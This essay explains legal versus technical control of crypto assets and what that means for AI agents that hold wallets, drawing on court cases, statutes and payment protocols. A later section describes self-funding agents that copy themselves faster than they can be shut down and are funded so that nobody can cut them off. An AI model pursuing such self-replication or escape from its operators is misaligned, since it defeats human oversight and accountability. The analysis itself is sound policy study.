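# Legal control and technical control of assets held by AI agents

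## What a private key controls and what a court order does

Legal control of an asset is a right or power over it that a court recognises, such as title (ownership) or the benefit of an order. Technical control is the practical ability to move the asset, freeze it or stop it from moving, regardless of who has the legal right to it. With most property, courts can bring technical control into line with legal control, because a bailiff can carry off a painting and a bank will change a balance when a judge orders it to. With crypto assets such as bitcoin, a court may rule that an asset belongs to one person while only someone else can move it. A bitcoin is an entry in a ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly, and the entry changes only when someone supplies a digital signature made with a secret number, the private key.

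Software can use a private key as easily as a person can, so an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as payments without approval of each step, can spend from a crypto wallet. A judge cannot imprison the agent. Some proposals for constraining such agents rely on the law's power over people, others on whoever has the technical power to stop the agent, and others on wallets and networks designed to accommodate court orders. Much of the evidence on which of these could work comes from disputes among people in which the court ruled for one person but another held the keys.

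### How a signature moves an asset

In a blockchain, a group of computers called nodes jointly maintain a ledger and reach consensus on its current state, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues explain in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). To move bitcoin, someone broadcasts a signed message that identifies the coins, the amount and the destination address. Each node then checks the signature independently.

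The arithmetic shows exactly what the check covers. In ECDSA, the scheme that Bitcoin started with and that ordinary Ethereum accounts also use, the private key is a random whole number *d*. The matching public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times. Getting from *d* to *Q* is quick; the scheme's security rests on the difficulty of going the other way. To sign, the wallet software boils the message down to a number *z*, picks a fresh random number *k*, and computes two values (all divisions here are modulo a fixed large prime):

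- *r*, the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*
- *s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*

The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature. A node can check it without *d* by computing the point (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*. Because *Q* = *dG*, this equals ((*z* + *rd*)/*s*)*G*, which is *kG*, so its horizontal coordinate is *r* and the signature passes. If anyone alters the destination in transit, *z* changes and the check fails.

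The node checks the signature (*r*, *s*) against the transaction hash *z* and the public key *Q*, and the result is either valid or invalid. It also confirms that *Q* belongs to the address and that nobody has already spent the coins. None of these checks uses the owner's name, a contract of sale or a judgment, so a signature that a thief makes with a copied key is as valid as the owner's. Allen and colleagues list irreversibility among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies, along with the ability to open accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. Unless the network's rules change, transferred coins come back only if whoever holds the new key signs a transaction returning them.

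A private key gives its holder a kind of control that a bank password does not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which produces guidance on English law and new technology, compares the two at length in a report for judges published in March 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), knowing the password to a bank account is not genuine control, because the customer's asset is a debt that the bank owes, and deleting a ledger entry does not extinguish the debt. The holder of a private key can move the asset itself, independently of any court decision. If a customer loses a password, the bank will issue a new one, as a legal briefing on JD Supra points out, whereas only the holder of the private key can deal with a bitcoin.

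Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) explains that English lawyers treat this kind of control as the counterpart of possession, the physical hold a person has on a tangible thing. The comparison helps separate control from ownership, since a thief can possess a stolen bicycle without owning it. It doesn't help with enforcement, because an officer can take a bicycle from someone who refuses to let go but can't take a private key that someone has memorized.

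### Who can sign

The simplest arrangement is self-custody, in which people hold their own private keys and no company can move the asset. Ping Fai Yuen, the claimant in a pending English case, kept his bitcoin this way. The High Court judgment *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (Cotter, 2026) describes a "cold" wallet, which has no internet connection, on a small device with a six-digit PIN. Anyone with its "seed phrase" of 24 random words could recreate the wallet on another device. The device stores the key and makes signatures, but contains no bitcoin. A person can therefore keep the device and still lose control of the bitcoin if someone else learns the phrase. Yuen alleges that his estranged wife covertly recorded him to learn his.

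Many people let a custodian, such as an exchange, hold the key. The customer logs in and gives instructions, and the company signs the transaction. In a Reuters Legal News column carried by Kitco (2025), Joseph Cioffi suggests that many of the world's more than half a billion crypto holders use custodial wallets, some without realising it. Whether these customers own the coins depends heavily on the company's terms. When the lender Celsius went bankrupt, a New York court held in 2023 that more than $4 billion in its "Earn" accounts belonged to the bankruptcy estate, because the terms gave Celsius "all right and title". In the same year, a New Jersey court held that customers owned the $300 million in custodial wallets at BlockFi, another failed lender, whose terms left title with them.

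Some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them without the holder's signature. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC (a token meant to hold the value of one dollar), can put an address on a blocklist so that the USDC there can't be moved. Bitcoin has no issuer, so no one can freeze it this way.

USDC balances sit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules. Other smart contracts lend money, trade it, or hold it in escrow and release it when a condition in the code is met. In practice, control over these contracts depends on whether anybody has kept the power to override the program.

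A multi-signature wallet divides control among several keys and moves assets only when enough holders sign. If any *m* of *n* holders can move the assets, a court needs *m* of them to obey for a transfer, but *n* − *m* + 1 of them to obey to prevent any transfer. With a threshold of two out of five, two holders must cooperate to pay a judgment and four to secure a freeze. Requiring several signatures does not guarantee protection against theft. According to Cioffi, the hackers who took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in early 2025 struck during a routine transfer out of a multi-signature cold wallet.

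### What courts can order

A court's mildest remedy is to declare who owns an asset. The declaration settles ownership between the parties but does not move the asset. It also gives anyone willing to follow the law, such as an exchange that later receives the coins, a reason to refuse anyone who is not the owner.

Courts can also order a person to do something, such as pay damages, transfer the coins or disclose information, or to refrain from doing something. Two such orders recur in crypto disputes because courts grant them early, before the claimant has proved its case. A freezing order forbids a person to dispose of assets before judgment, whether or not the claimant has any right to those particular assets. A proprietary injunction protects specific assets that the claimant says it owns. A person who disobeys either order is in contempt of court and can be fined or imprisoned.

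The same pressure has been most productive against third parties. An exchange with an office and a bank account has good reason to comply with a court order. *Crypto in insolvency* (Iqbal, 2026), a practitioner's article on recovering assets from bankrupt debtors, describes third-party debt orders, which courts use to compel exchanges to send a debtor's assets to the liquidator. Courts also use disclosure orders to get transaction records and internet addresses from exchanges. An early English example is *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), in which hackers had demanded a ransom in bitcoin and the coins had ended up at an exchange. The judge granted a proprietary injunction in a claim that named the exchange's operators as well as the hackers.

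Finally, a court can forfeit assets to the state. In October 2026, Britain and China both had proceedings under way over bitcoin that Britain had already seized. Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case* (2026) reports that a Tianjin court had agreed to hear prosecutors' request to confiscate nearly 62,000 bitcoin connected to a suspected fund-raising fraud. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports that a judge in London ruled that Chinese law must determine whether the fraud's victims are owed a share, which improves Britain's chances of keeping the coins. A confiscation order from the Tianjin court could change who owns the coins under Chinese law, but moving them would still require British cooperation.

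Lawyers distinguish orders that bind a person (*in personam*) from orders directed at a thing (*in rem*). A freezing order binds a person and does not change who holds title. *In rem* forfeiture is directed at the asset, and the new title can be valid even against people who never came to court. Someone still has to transfer the asset, however, and transferring bitcoin in self-custody requires a signature, so an order directed at the coins becomes an attempt to influence whoever can sign. Iqbal describes liquidators making this shift, from seizing the asset to "squeezing the debtor", and notes that in the extreme case, where a debtor memorises the seed phrase and destroys the device, no third party can make the transfer. The article also reports that courts are increasingly willing to threaten prison to get keys, though it cites no case in which the threat worked.

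### Title and key

Title and key can combine in four ways.

| | Can sign | Cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Has title** | Yuen until August 2023, with his own bitcoin and his own key | Yuen since August 2023, still the owner, with the coins at addresses he cannot sign for |
| **Has no title** | Cryptopia, a New Zealand exchange that had sole control of the keys to coins its customers owned | Celsius "Earn" customers, whose terms had given the company title and who held no keys |

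A judgment changes little when the same person owns an asset and holds its private key. The difficult cases are the owner who cannot sign and the non-owner who can, and both usually arise in the same dispute. Separating ownership from the key need not cause trouble. Customers of the exchange Cryptopia owned coins without holding the keys while it was open, and when it failed they had a liquidator and a court to deal with. The High Court of New Zealand held in 2020 that Cryptopia had kept the coins on trust for them.

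Yuen has been less successful. On 2 August 2023 someone moved his 2,323 bitcoin, worth between £160 million and £180 million over the course of the case, and after several more transactions the coins ended up at 71 addresses. None of these is at an exchange, so there is no custodian to serve with an order. The coins have not moved since 21 December 2023. His wife accepts that they are not hers. In November 2025 a judge ordered her to hand over any relevant PINs, passphrases and recovery seeds, and she replied, in essentially one sentence, that she was unaware of any such information. Cotter called this a bare denial and found that Yuen had shown a very high probability of success.

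The ruling is interim, and nobody has proved a theft. The barrister for the wife suggested that the wife's sister or a third party may have taken the coins. If so, the bitcoin would stay where it is even if the wife obeyed every court order. Yuen's ownership is about as secure as a claimant could hope for, but Yuen has not yet recovered any of the coins.

### An AI agent with a wallet

The operator of an AI agent, the person or company that deploys it and sets its task, can give it money to spend. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a developer funds a wallet with stablecoins, typically USDC, and the agent buys data, computing power or help from a more capable model without asking anyone to approve each purchase. Most of these payments use x402, a payment protocol that the exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. *Can Trustless Agents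 Be Trusted?* (2026) explains how it works. The agent's software requests something from a web server, the server returns a "payment required" code with its terms, and the software repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, and over 87% were for less than ten cents.

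On the ledger, an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer, so those counts don't show whether an agent, a simple script or a person was behind each payment. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the totals cannot be read as adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them. The sums are also small. TRM Labs, another analytics firm, found about $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025. That is an average of 26 cents a payment, and the total is roughly a quarter of the value of Yuen's coins.

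How much freedom a wallet gives an agent is unsettled. *The Agent Economy* (2026) presents wallets built as smart contracts as a route to "genuinely autonomous agents" that earn enough to support themselves. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency can produce agents that nobody can stop, but they leave it to further research to establish which of these threats are realistic. Smart-contract wallets can also restrict an agent. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which agents spend from a shared pool under mandates issued by their owners, and a smart contract enforces the spending limits.

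For now, an agent's wallet usually has a developer who funds it, and a court that can find the developer can order them to act. This could change, because an operator can arrange for the key to stay inside protected hardware where no person can read it. Yuen's case already shows how an order can fail when the person who receives it will not sign, or perhaps never could.

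## The case for governing AI agents through law

Courts rarely move assets themselves. They order people to do it, and most people comply because they have homes, bank accounts or businesses to lose. Lawyers who believe that law can govern crypto assets argue that a private key shows who can move an asset but doesn't settle who owns it. A court decides who owns it and then gives orders to people and companies. The court doesn't need to be able to sign transactions, because almost anyone who wants to sell the asset, borrow against it or spend it must eventually deal with a person or company within a court's reach. The same should hold when an AI agent does the signing, because somebody set up the agent's wallet and put money in it.

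The most senior judge associated with this position is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales and chair of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) sees an opportunity for English law to provide a predictable foundation for both digital trading and the use of AI. Iqbal makes the practical argument that even if the code is unbreakable, the law can reach the individuals and intermediaries who control it.

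### Why a key does not prove ownership

*Cryptographic Control as Fiduciary Power*, an essay by Craig Wright on the blog singulargrit, contains one of the clearest statements of the argument. Wright claimed for years to have invented Bitcoin, until an English judge ruled in March 2024 that he had not written its founding paper (Fortune, 2024), but his essay is orthodox on this point. Agents, trustees and mortgage lenders often have the power to dispose of property that belongs to somebody else. A trustee can sell a family's shares, for example, and a court will make the trustee account for the money. Wright thinks people make two opposite mistakes about crypto assets. Some treat the ability to transfer a coin as ownership of it. Others assume that because nobody can reverse a transfer, the law can't hold the person who made it responsible. In his view, courts don't need to reverse the transfer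 because they can order that person to pay the money back.

English courts have not accepted the view, which New Law Journal attributes to some Bitcoin purists, that whoever can use a wallet's key is entitled to the wallet. In the case that most influenced their approach, the claimant had given up the coins and did not know who had them.

### Orders against people nobody can name

In that case, *AA v Persons Unknown*, the hackers encrypted a company's computer systems in October 2019. The company's insurer paid the ransom by buying 109.25 bitcoin for $950,000 and sending them to the hackers' address. Investigators traced 96 of the coins to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary, *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), the insurer sued the unknown hackers, the unknown people who now controlled the 96 coins, and the two companies that ran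 Bitfinex.

The insurer had no contract with whoever held the coins, so it needed a property right. The Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2025) explains that property rights can in principle be enforced against anyone, whereas a personal right binds only someone who has taken on a duty. But English law traditionally recognised only two kinds of personal property: tangible things and legal claims, such as a bank balance. Bitcoin fitted neither, because it isn't tangible and nobody owes the holder anything.

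Mr Justice Bryan held that the old cases had not set a complete list of the kinds of property. English courts had already accepted milk quotas and carbon emissions allowances as property. He found that Bitcoin met the test from a 1965 House of Lords decision, under which property must be definable, identifiable by other people, capable of passing to them, and to some degree permanent.

He then granted a proprietary injunction over the 96 coins and ordered the defendants to provide names and addresses. Bitfinex was meant to identify the people who controlled the coins, and those people were meant to identify the hackers. The judge allowed the insurer to serve the papers by email. He sat in private so that the hackers would not hear of the application and move the coins before the order reached anyone.

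The ruling has limits. Bryan heard only the insurer's side, and he adjourned its applications for a freezing order and for the special disclosure orders that English courts make against third parties. The barristers' chambers 3VB point out in *Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts receives first judicial approval* that the insurer had only to show a serious issue to be tried. The coins were also linked to an exchange, which made this a favourable case for a claimant.

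Later judges went further. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), Mr Justice Butcher found it at least arguable that a crypto asset is located wherever its owner is domiciled, according to a summary on the case-law site swarb.co.uk. This would give a coin a legal location based on its owner, even though it has no physical one. *Freezing Crypto Fetch.Ai v Persons Unknown* analyses a 2021 case in which another judge decided that he could order the exchange Binance to identify the customers who had received the claimants' coins.

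Judges have also adapted how legal papers are delivered. In August 2023 a judge named Bryan made a worldwide freezing order and allowed the claimant to serve it by Facebook message, text and WhatsApp, and by sending a unique digital token to the wallets concerned. None of the defendants responded. The National Archives publish a later judgment in the case.

These cases are useful for governing AI agents because they let a claimant describe a defendant without naming one. An order against "persons unknown" who control certain coins applies to the people behind a wallet whether they sign transactions by hand or let software do it, and the claimant does not have to find out which before asking for the order. Getting anyone to obey the order is harder, as the unanswered token shows.

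### The 2025 Act and the report on control

The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which came into force on 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, confirmed the direction of the case law. Under its one operative section, a thing, including a digital thing, can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a tangible thing nor a legal claim. The Act does not list the assets that qualify, define control or set out how anyone acquires title.

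Yuen's case was an early test of how much the Act had changed. One of his claims was for conversion, which makes a person liable for interfering with someone else's goods even if they acted innocently. His lawyers argued that after the Act judges could extend conversion to digital property. Mondaq's *Digital property and the limits of conversion* reports that Cotter struck the claim out because the House of Lords had confined conversion to tangible things. According to DLA Piper, claimants like Yuen can still sue for proprietary restitution, unjust enrichment and breach of confidence. So English law protects bitcoin as property but doesn't give its owner the simplest claim available to the owner of a stolen bicycle. Cotter left open whether courts might develop a similar claim for digital assets.

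The Taskforce's March 2026 report addresses what it means to control a digital asset, a question that Parliament left alone. The Law Commission had already described control as a matter of fact in its 2023 report, quoted in A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets*. Control is the ability to "exclude or permit access to a thing" and to put it to its uses, and a thief with a copied key has that ability. The Taskforce's report is meant to describe how people control digital assets in practice and so help courts identify the legal or equitable owner, according to LawtechUK's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* page. (An equitable owner is someone for whose benefit another person holds the asset, as with a trust.) The ability to sign transactions is therefore evidence of ownership, but a judge must still decide who owns the asset.

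The report covers more kinds of control than one person holding one key. DLA Piper's summary lists shared control, as in multi-signature wallets; control through smart contracts; and delegated and layered control, in which a third party such as a custodian holds keys for the beneficial owner. Suppose a customer uses an app, the app's developer keeps its customers' coins at an exchange, and the exchange leaves the keys with a specialist custodian. The customer may own the coins, the custodian can move them, and the developer and the exchange can each pass on an instruction or refuse to. A claimant who wants to stop a transfer can choose which of these companies to pursue. The report's panel recommends that courts examine each system separately, because "custody" can cover very different arrangements.

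The report does not bind courts, and it acknowledges a difficulty that better analysis can't remove. Mayer Brown notes that some privacy systems hide transactions or the controller's identity, which limits what anyone can prove without the controller's cooperation.

English lawyers also disagree about whether control of a digital asset gives its holder any title. Possession of tangible goods does, and even a thief's title is good against everyone except someone with a better one. Sheehan argues in *Digital Assets* that the Law Commission's proposals for extending this idea to digital assets are unnecessary and conceptually incoherent. Neither side thinks a thief's control defeats the true owner.

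### American and international rules

American lawmakers defined control by statute. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model commercial law that each US state enacts separately. Amendments from 2022 added Article 12, which covers "controllable electronic records", a category broad enough to include bitcoin, ether and stablecoins. About 35 US jurisdictions had enacted the amendments by spring 2026, according to Croke Fairchild's *Control Is the New Possession* (2026). New York's version took effect on 3 June.

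Under section 12-105, which appears in full in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a person has control if the record or the system behind it gives that person:

- the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record
- the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control
- a ready way to show that they have these powers, for example with a cryptographic key

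A power can count as "exclusive" here even when it is shared. Suppose an operator and a wallet company each hold one key to an agent's wallet, and the company did not sell the operator the assets. If both must sign, both can have control. If the company can sign alone but the operator needs the company's signature, the operator's own power is not exclusive. The operator can still have control through the company if the company acknowledges that it holds the assets on the operator's behalf.

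Control has consequences under Article 12 that it does not have in the English report. A lender who takes control of a borrower's bitcoin ranks ahead of one who only registered an interest in it, even if the registration came first. More importantly for victims of theft, a buyer who obtains control for value, in good faith, and without notice of anyone else's property claim takes the asset free of that claim. This rule protects an innocent person who buys from a thief, though the thief can't benefit from it directly. Although American law distinguishes title from control, a transfer of control to such a buyer can therefore extinguish the original owner's title.

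In May 2023, UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, adopted principles on digital assets that follow a similar pattern. Dechert's *UNIDROIT adopts Principles On Digital Assets And Private Law* explains that the principles treat control as a matter of fact that includes the exclusive ability to prevent others from obtaining substantially all of the asset's benefit. They also protect innocent buyers. Gullifer's (2024) outline shows that they leave much to each country's other law and serve partly as a checklist for states deciding whether to legislate.

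These texts agree that digital assets can be property and that control is a question of fact, but they do not yet provide a single international definition of control. Vos reports that a separate taskforce, which compared the law in seven jurisdictions in February 2026, still has to develop a technology-neutral definition, along with rules on when a good-faith buyer gets clean title. The gap matters because a thief or an agent can send a coin abroad as easily as within a country.

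### From a person's wallet to an agent's

At the launch of the Taskforce's report, Naseem Naqvi, who heads the British Blockchain Association, asked who bears legal responsibility when AI agents operate wallets "without any human in the loop" (Naqvi, 2026). That is a question about liability, which depends on further law, but the doctrine on control already contains an answer to the narrower question of whose wallet it is.

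On the legal view, an agent's wallet always belongs to some person, because the agent is not a legal person and can't own the money in it. Section 12-105 gives each power it lists to a "person", and an agent that signs payments is a tool that person uses to exercise those powers, much like a program a company uses to pay its suppliers overnight. The agent's earnings also belong to a person, normally the operator. Vos has suggested that English common law may also prove well equipped to deal with harms from AI, though he was anticipating the conclusion of a Taskforce statement that was not yet finished.

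Wright's essay proposes a method for custodians that also suits agents well. He recommends drawing a "power map" of everyone who can move an asset, veto a transfer, replace a key, pause a contract or upgrade its code. For a typical agent that pays in USDC, the map would include the developer who funds the wallet, any company that holds a key or part of one, anyone who can change the wallet's smart contract, and Circle, which can block the address. A court can therefore address an order to several people and companies, even if the agent chooses each purchase alone.

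If an operator seals the key inside hardware so that no person can use it, and keeps no other power over the wallet, it is hard to say who has control under section 12-105. Under one provision, control remains exclusive even if the system has a protocol programmed to transfer the asset. Croke Fairchild explains that this covers lending programs that automatically sell a borrower's collateral. The provision may not help here, because it concerns the programming of the record or its system, and an agent is usually a separate program that uses a key from outside. The operator would probably still own the money, but a court could declare this and have nobody to order to move it.

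### When nobody obeys

The main objection is that legal title is useless unless someone is willing to comply or a court can reach them. Iqbal, who is otherwise confident about enforcement, concedes that calling an asset property is "meaningless if you cannot seize it". The defendants who ignored the token in their wallets were unreachable in practice. Yuen still has no coins even though the court can reach the defendant in his case.

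Defenders of legal control reply that a court can make an asset less valuable to a wrongdoer without recovering it. Someone who steals bitcoin usually wants to spend the proceeds, and exchanges that comply with court orders may refuse the coins or report the customer. Iqbal describes how investigators link private wallets to accounts at exchanges that have checked their customers' identities, and argues that tighter regulation of the services people use to cash out is leaving debtors with fewer places to hide assets. If buyers willing to take the risk will pay only £60 million for stolen coins worth £100 million, theft is less profitable and fewer people will attempt it, especially when they also risk prison.

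That is a good argument about deterrence, but it does little for the victim. In the example, the thief still has £60 million and the owner has nothing. It is also hard to tell when the law has had this effect. Yuen's coins haven't moved, perhaps because whoever controls them fears being traced, but that person may also have lost the seed phrase or be waiting.

The protection for innocent buyers weakens the reply further. Under Article 12, one buyer who pays a fair price without notice of the theft can take the coins free of the owner's claim, after which they are worth as much as any others. An exchange that screens deposits with tracing software will probably discover the claim, but a less careful buyer may not. Some thieves can also avoid exchanges for long periods. In Law360's *DeFi Accountability Issues Exposed By Binance Hack*, lawyers say the $6.4 billion theft from Binance showed how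 decentralised finance, meaning trading and lending through smart contracts, can help attackers move assets beyond the reach of freezing powers.

Deterrence works on an operator who has something to lose, but not on an AI agent whose operator has disappeared. Blocked resale matters less to an agent than to a thief, because an agent can spend its money directly on data and computing power and may never need to exchange it for pounds or dollars. Its payments are usually too small for a seller to investigate or for a claimant to sue over individually. If the agent holds USDC, a court can still order Circle, the issuer, to freeze it. If it holds bitcoin and finds sellers who make no checks, a claimant would have to persuade each of those sellers to stop serving it.

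## The case that whoever holds the keys governs

Yuen's failure to recover his bitcoin can be read more bluntly than lawyers prefer, as showing that whoever can sign transactions governs the asset and that the court has merely expressed an opinion about it. This is a descriptive claim about who has power now. Some people who want to restrain AI agents start from the same premise, that a court can't sign or block a transaction itself. They argue that legal action comes too late, so anyone who wants to govern an agent must hold a technical means of stopping it before anything goes wrong. This prescriptive claim can be true even if the descriptive one is false, because a court might eventually recover every stolen coin and still be too slow to restrain software that pays in seconds.

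### From crypto anarchy to "code is law"

The descriptive claim is about twenty years older than Bitcoin. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, Timothy May (1988), a former Intel physicist, predicted that people would do business and negotiate electronic contracts without learning each other's legal names. He expected relays and "tamper-proof boxes" to make messages untraceable, and reputation to matter more in business than credit ratings did at the time. May circulated the text at a cryptography conference in 1988 and read it in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group that promoted cryptography as a defence against state power.

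May was mainly describing how to hide people. A court can't put pressure on someone it can't identify, whatever that person owns. Bitcoin hid people only partly, because its ledger is public and investigators can often trace coins to an exchange.

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, was more interested in people who know each other and have made a deal. His example is a car bought on credit. An ordinary lock keeps thieves out, but it also keeps out the lender when the borrower stops paying. The designer adds a back door for the lender, then makes it open only after a missed payment. *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* describes the last version, in which the final payment permanently switches off the back door. Under a lease, the final payment would switch off the driver's access instead. Each redesign makes the security system follow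 the contract's terms more closely.

Szabo wanted to make contracts harder to break, and he drew on legal principles as well as computer security. In the car example, a borrower might withhold a payment because the brakes are faulty. A judge could consider that reason, but the lock responds only to the missed payment.

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig popularised the slogan "code is law" in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he meant the way the physical or digital world is built. A speed bump, for example, slows a driver who ignores the speed limit. Online, the architecture is code, often written by companies with their own interests. Lessig warned that the choices made in writing it can regulate people as effectively as legislation without the same public scrutiny.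 He also thought that governments could regulate code by regulating the companies that write it. People often quote the slogan to mean that whatever a program does is final, which is not what Lessig meant.

Aaron Wright (not Craig Wright) and Primavera De Filippi came closer to the descriptive claim in a 2015 paper, *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia*. They used "lex cryptographia" to mean rules that smart contracts and decentralised organisations administer automatically. They predicted that governments and large companies could lose some of their ability to control people's activities by existing means. But they concluded that lawmakers would need new ways to regulate blockchains, which would be pointless if control of the keys always overrode the law.

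In the recent *Not your keys, not your justice*, James Ramsden, a practising lawyer, argues that self-custody has made many traditional methods of recovery obsolete, because an exchange can obey an order only while it still holds the coins. He says that successful recoveries under court orders have fallen sharply, but he gives no figures, and his main examples are unreported Californian divorces in which husbands said they had lost their keys. He also describes people who avoid regulated companies by using smart contracts to swap bitcoin for Tether, a stablecoin. This is a poor way to escape a court, because Tether's issuer can freeze its tokens, while bitcoin has no issuer who could do so.

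### The argument, premise by premise

Put as strictly as possible, the descriptive claim runs as follows:

1. An asset on a blockchain moves only when someone supplies a valid signature.
2. Only someone who has the private key can make that signature.
3. The court does not have the key.
4. The court cannot get anyone who has the key to use it or hand it over.
5. Therefore a judgment cannot move the asset.
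6. Whoever decides whether an asset moves governs it.
7. Therefore the key holder governs the asset, whatever the court decides.

Premise 1 is true of bitcoin under the network's present rules, but not of USDC, which Circle can freeze, or of any smart contract that someone can still change. Premise 2 depends on sound cryptography and a key that nobody can guess, and some keys have been guessable.

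Premise 3 describes a real difference between assets controlled by keys and older property. If a seller of land defies an order to sign the transfer, section 39 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 lets the High Court in England appoint someone else to sign, with the same effect as if the seller had signed. This would not work for a Bitcoin transfer, because a Bitcoin node would reject the appointee's signature.

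The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which cryptography doesn't support. A court can't sign, but it can fine or imprison someone who can. The argument looks stronger than it is because "the court can't sign" is easily confused with "the court can't get a signature". The second is true if the key holder is anonymous, lives somewhere the court can't reach, or would rather go to prison than pay. It is also true if nobody has the key any more. It is false for an exchange with a banking licence to lose, and probably for many individuals with a home and a job to lose. Premise 4 therefore has to be checked for each key holder.

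Premise 4 holds for an AI agent when no person can sign for it, as with a key sealed inside hardware, or when everyone who could sign is out of reach. An agent seems to fit the premise better than a person does, since the threat of prison does not affect it. But the operator can go to prison, and can often sign as well or transfer the agent's funds elsewhere.

Premise 6 is also doubtful, because governing an asset takes more than the power to block its transfer. If whoever controls Yuen's coins has not spent them for fear of arrest, then the key holder is blocking Yuen and the law is blocking the key holder, so neither can use the money.

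### The argument from speed

The prescriptive claim requires only that a transfer can finish before a court can intervene, which is nearly always true. Base, the blockchain that carries many agents' payments, adds a block about every two seconds. Ethereum takes about twelve seconds and Bitcoin about ten minutes. In *AA v Persons Unknown*, the hack took place in October 2019 and the insurer got its injunction in December.

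Courts can act quickly. The High Court keeps a judge on duty outside normal hours for emergencies. But somebody must first notice the loss, trace the asset and instruct lawyers. The order must then reach a person who can act on it. Even if all this took only four hours, an agent on Base could make thousands of payments in that time.

Hui Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that payments need controls that predictions do not, because a wallet's signature can change rights and obligations, whereas a trading model can be wrong without moving any money. In traditional finance, before software can trade, an institution has to open an account, check the customer's identity, grant permissions and settle who is liable. A blockchain address needs none of these steps, so Gong expects decentralised finance to be the most immediate testing ground for agents that trade with each other.

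Gong argues for "bounded autonomy", meaning that agents should act within mandates, leave evidence of what they did and remain accountable to a human or institutional principal. The reasons are partly commercial, since on this view a firm can safely give more work to an agent it can reliably limit.

A mandate enforced at the wallet is hard to evade, because every payment has to pass through there. AgentBank's smart contract, for example, refuses payments above an agent's spending limit. A written instruction to the agent is weaker, since the agent may misread it or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it.

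Such a limit also reduces how much an agent can lose before a court order takes effect. Suppose a wallet holds *B* dollars, the agent can spend at most *c* dollars a day, and an order takes *T* days to take effect. The most the agent can lose in that time is the smaller of *B* and *cT*. With $100,000 in the wallet, a limit of $500 a day and a two-week wait, that is $7,000. Without the limit, the agent could lose the full $100,000 in a single transaction. The limit has to cover total spending as well as individual payments, because an agent that paid 26 cents, the average in TRM Labs' data, every two seconds for two weeks would spend about $157,000.

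Speed matters even more if an agent can copy itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that pays for its own operation without ongoing human participation. It breaks even when its expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It becomes hard to remove when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

meaning that it starts new copies faster than other people shut them down. If it takes a court two weeks to have each copy shut down, each copy has to produce a replacement only once a fortnight. If somebody can shut a copy down in a minute, it needs a replacement every minute.

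Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility. The earnings they could cite in April 2026 were modest. One agent made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. AI models have improved considerably since then.

The developer's initial choice of wallet design determines whether anyone can stop such a system by cutting off its money. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer loses that power and the profits. In a mixed design, each copy keeps a private wallet and sends part of its surplus to a shared one, so the developer makes money but can't cut the copies off. Qu and colleagues expect the two designs that pay developers to appear first. Those payments might help a court find the developer.

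Defenders of legal control can answer that legislatures can act before a loss occurs. A legislature can require operators to install spending limits, much as it requires car makers to fit brakes, and penalise those who don't. The speed argument is a strong reason not to rely on court orders alone after a loss, but it doesn't show that operators would install a stop if the law didn't require one.

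### Who holds the stop

A technical stop works equally well for anyone who can operate it, including a disgruntled employee, a thief with a copied key or an official acting without authority. Szabo's lender might tamper with the back door so that it stays open after the final payment, and then lock out a driver who owes nothing.

Designers can reduce this danger by dividing the power. A key that can only pause a wallet is less valuable to a thief than one that can empty it, although the thief can still demand money to lift the pause. If several people have to agree to a pause, abuse becomes harder, but the pause also loses some of the speed it was designed for.

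Courts offer another remedy. The holder of a technical stop is usually a person or a company, so a judge can order them to use it, forbid them to use it or make them pay for misusing it. This creates a problem for anyone who claims that whoever holds the keys governs and also recommends giving someone a stop. If keyholders could always defy court judgments, nobody could hold the person with the stop to account. The recommendation is therefore much safer if the claim is wrong.

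### If the cryptography fails

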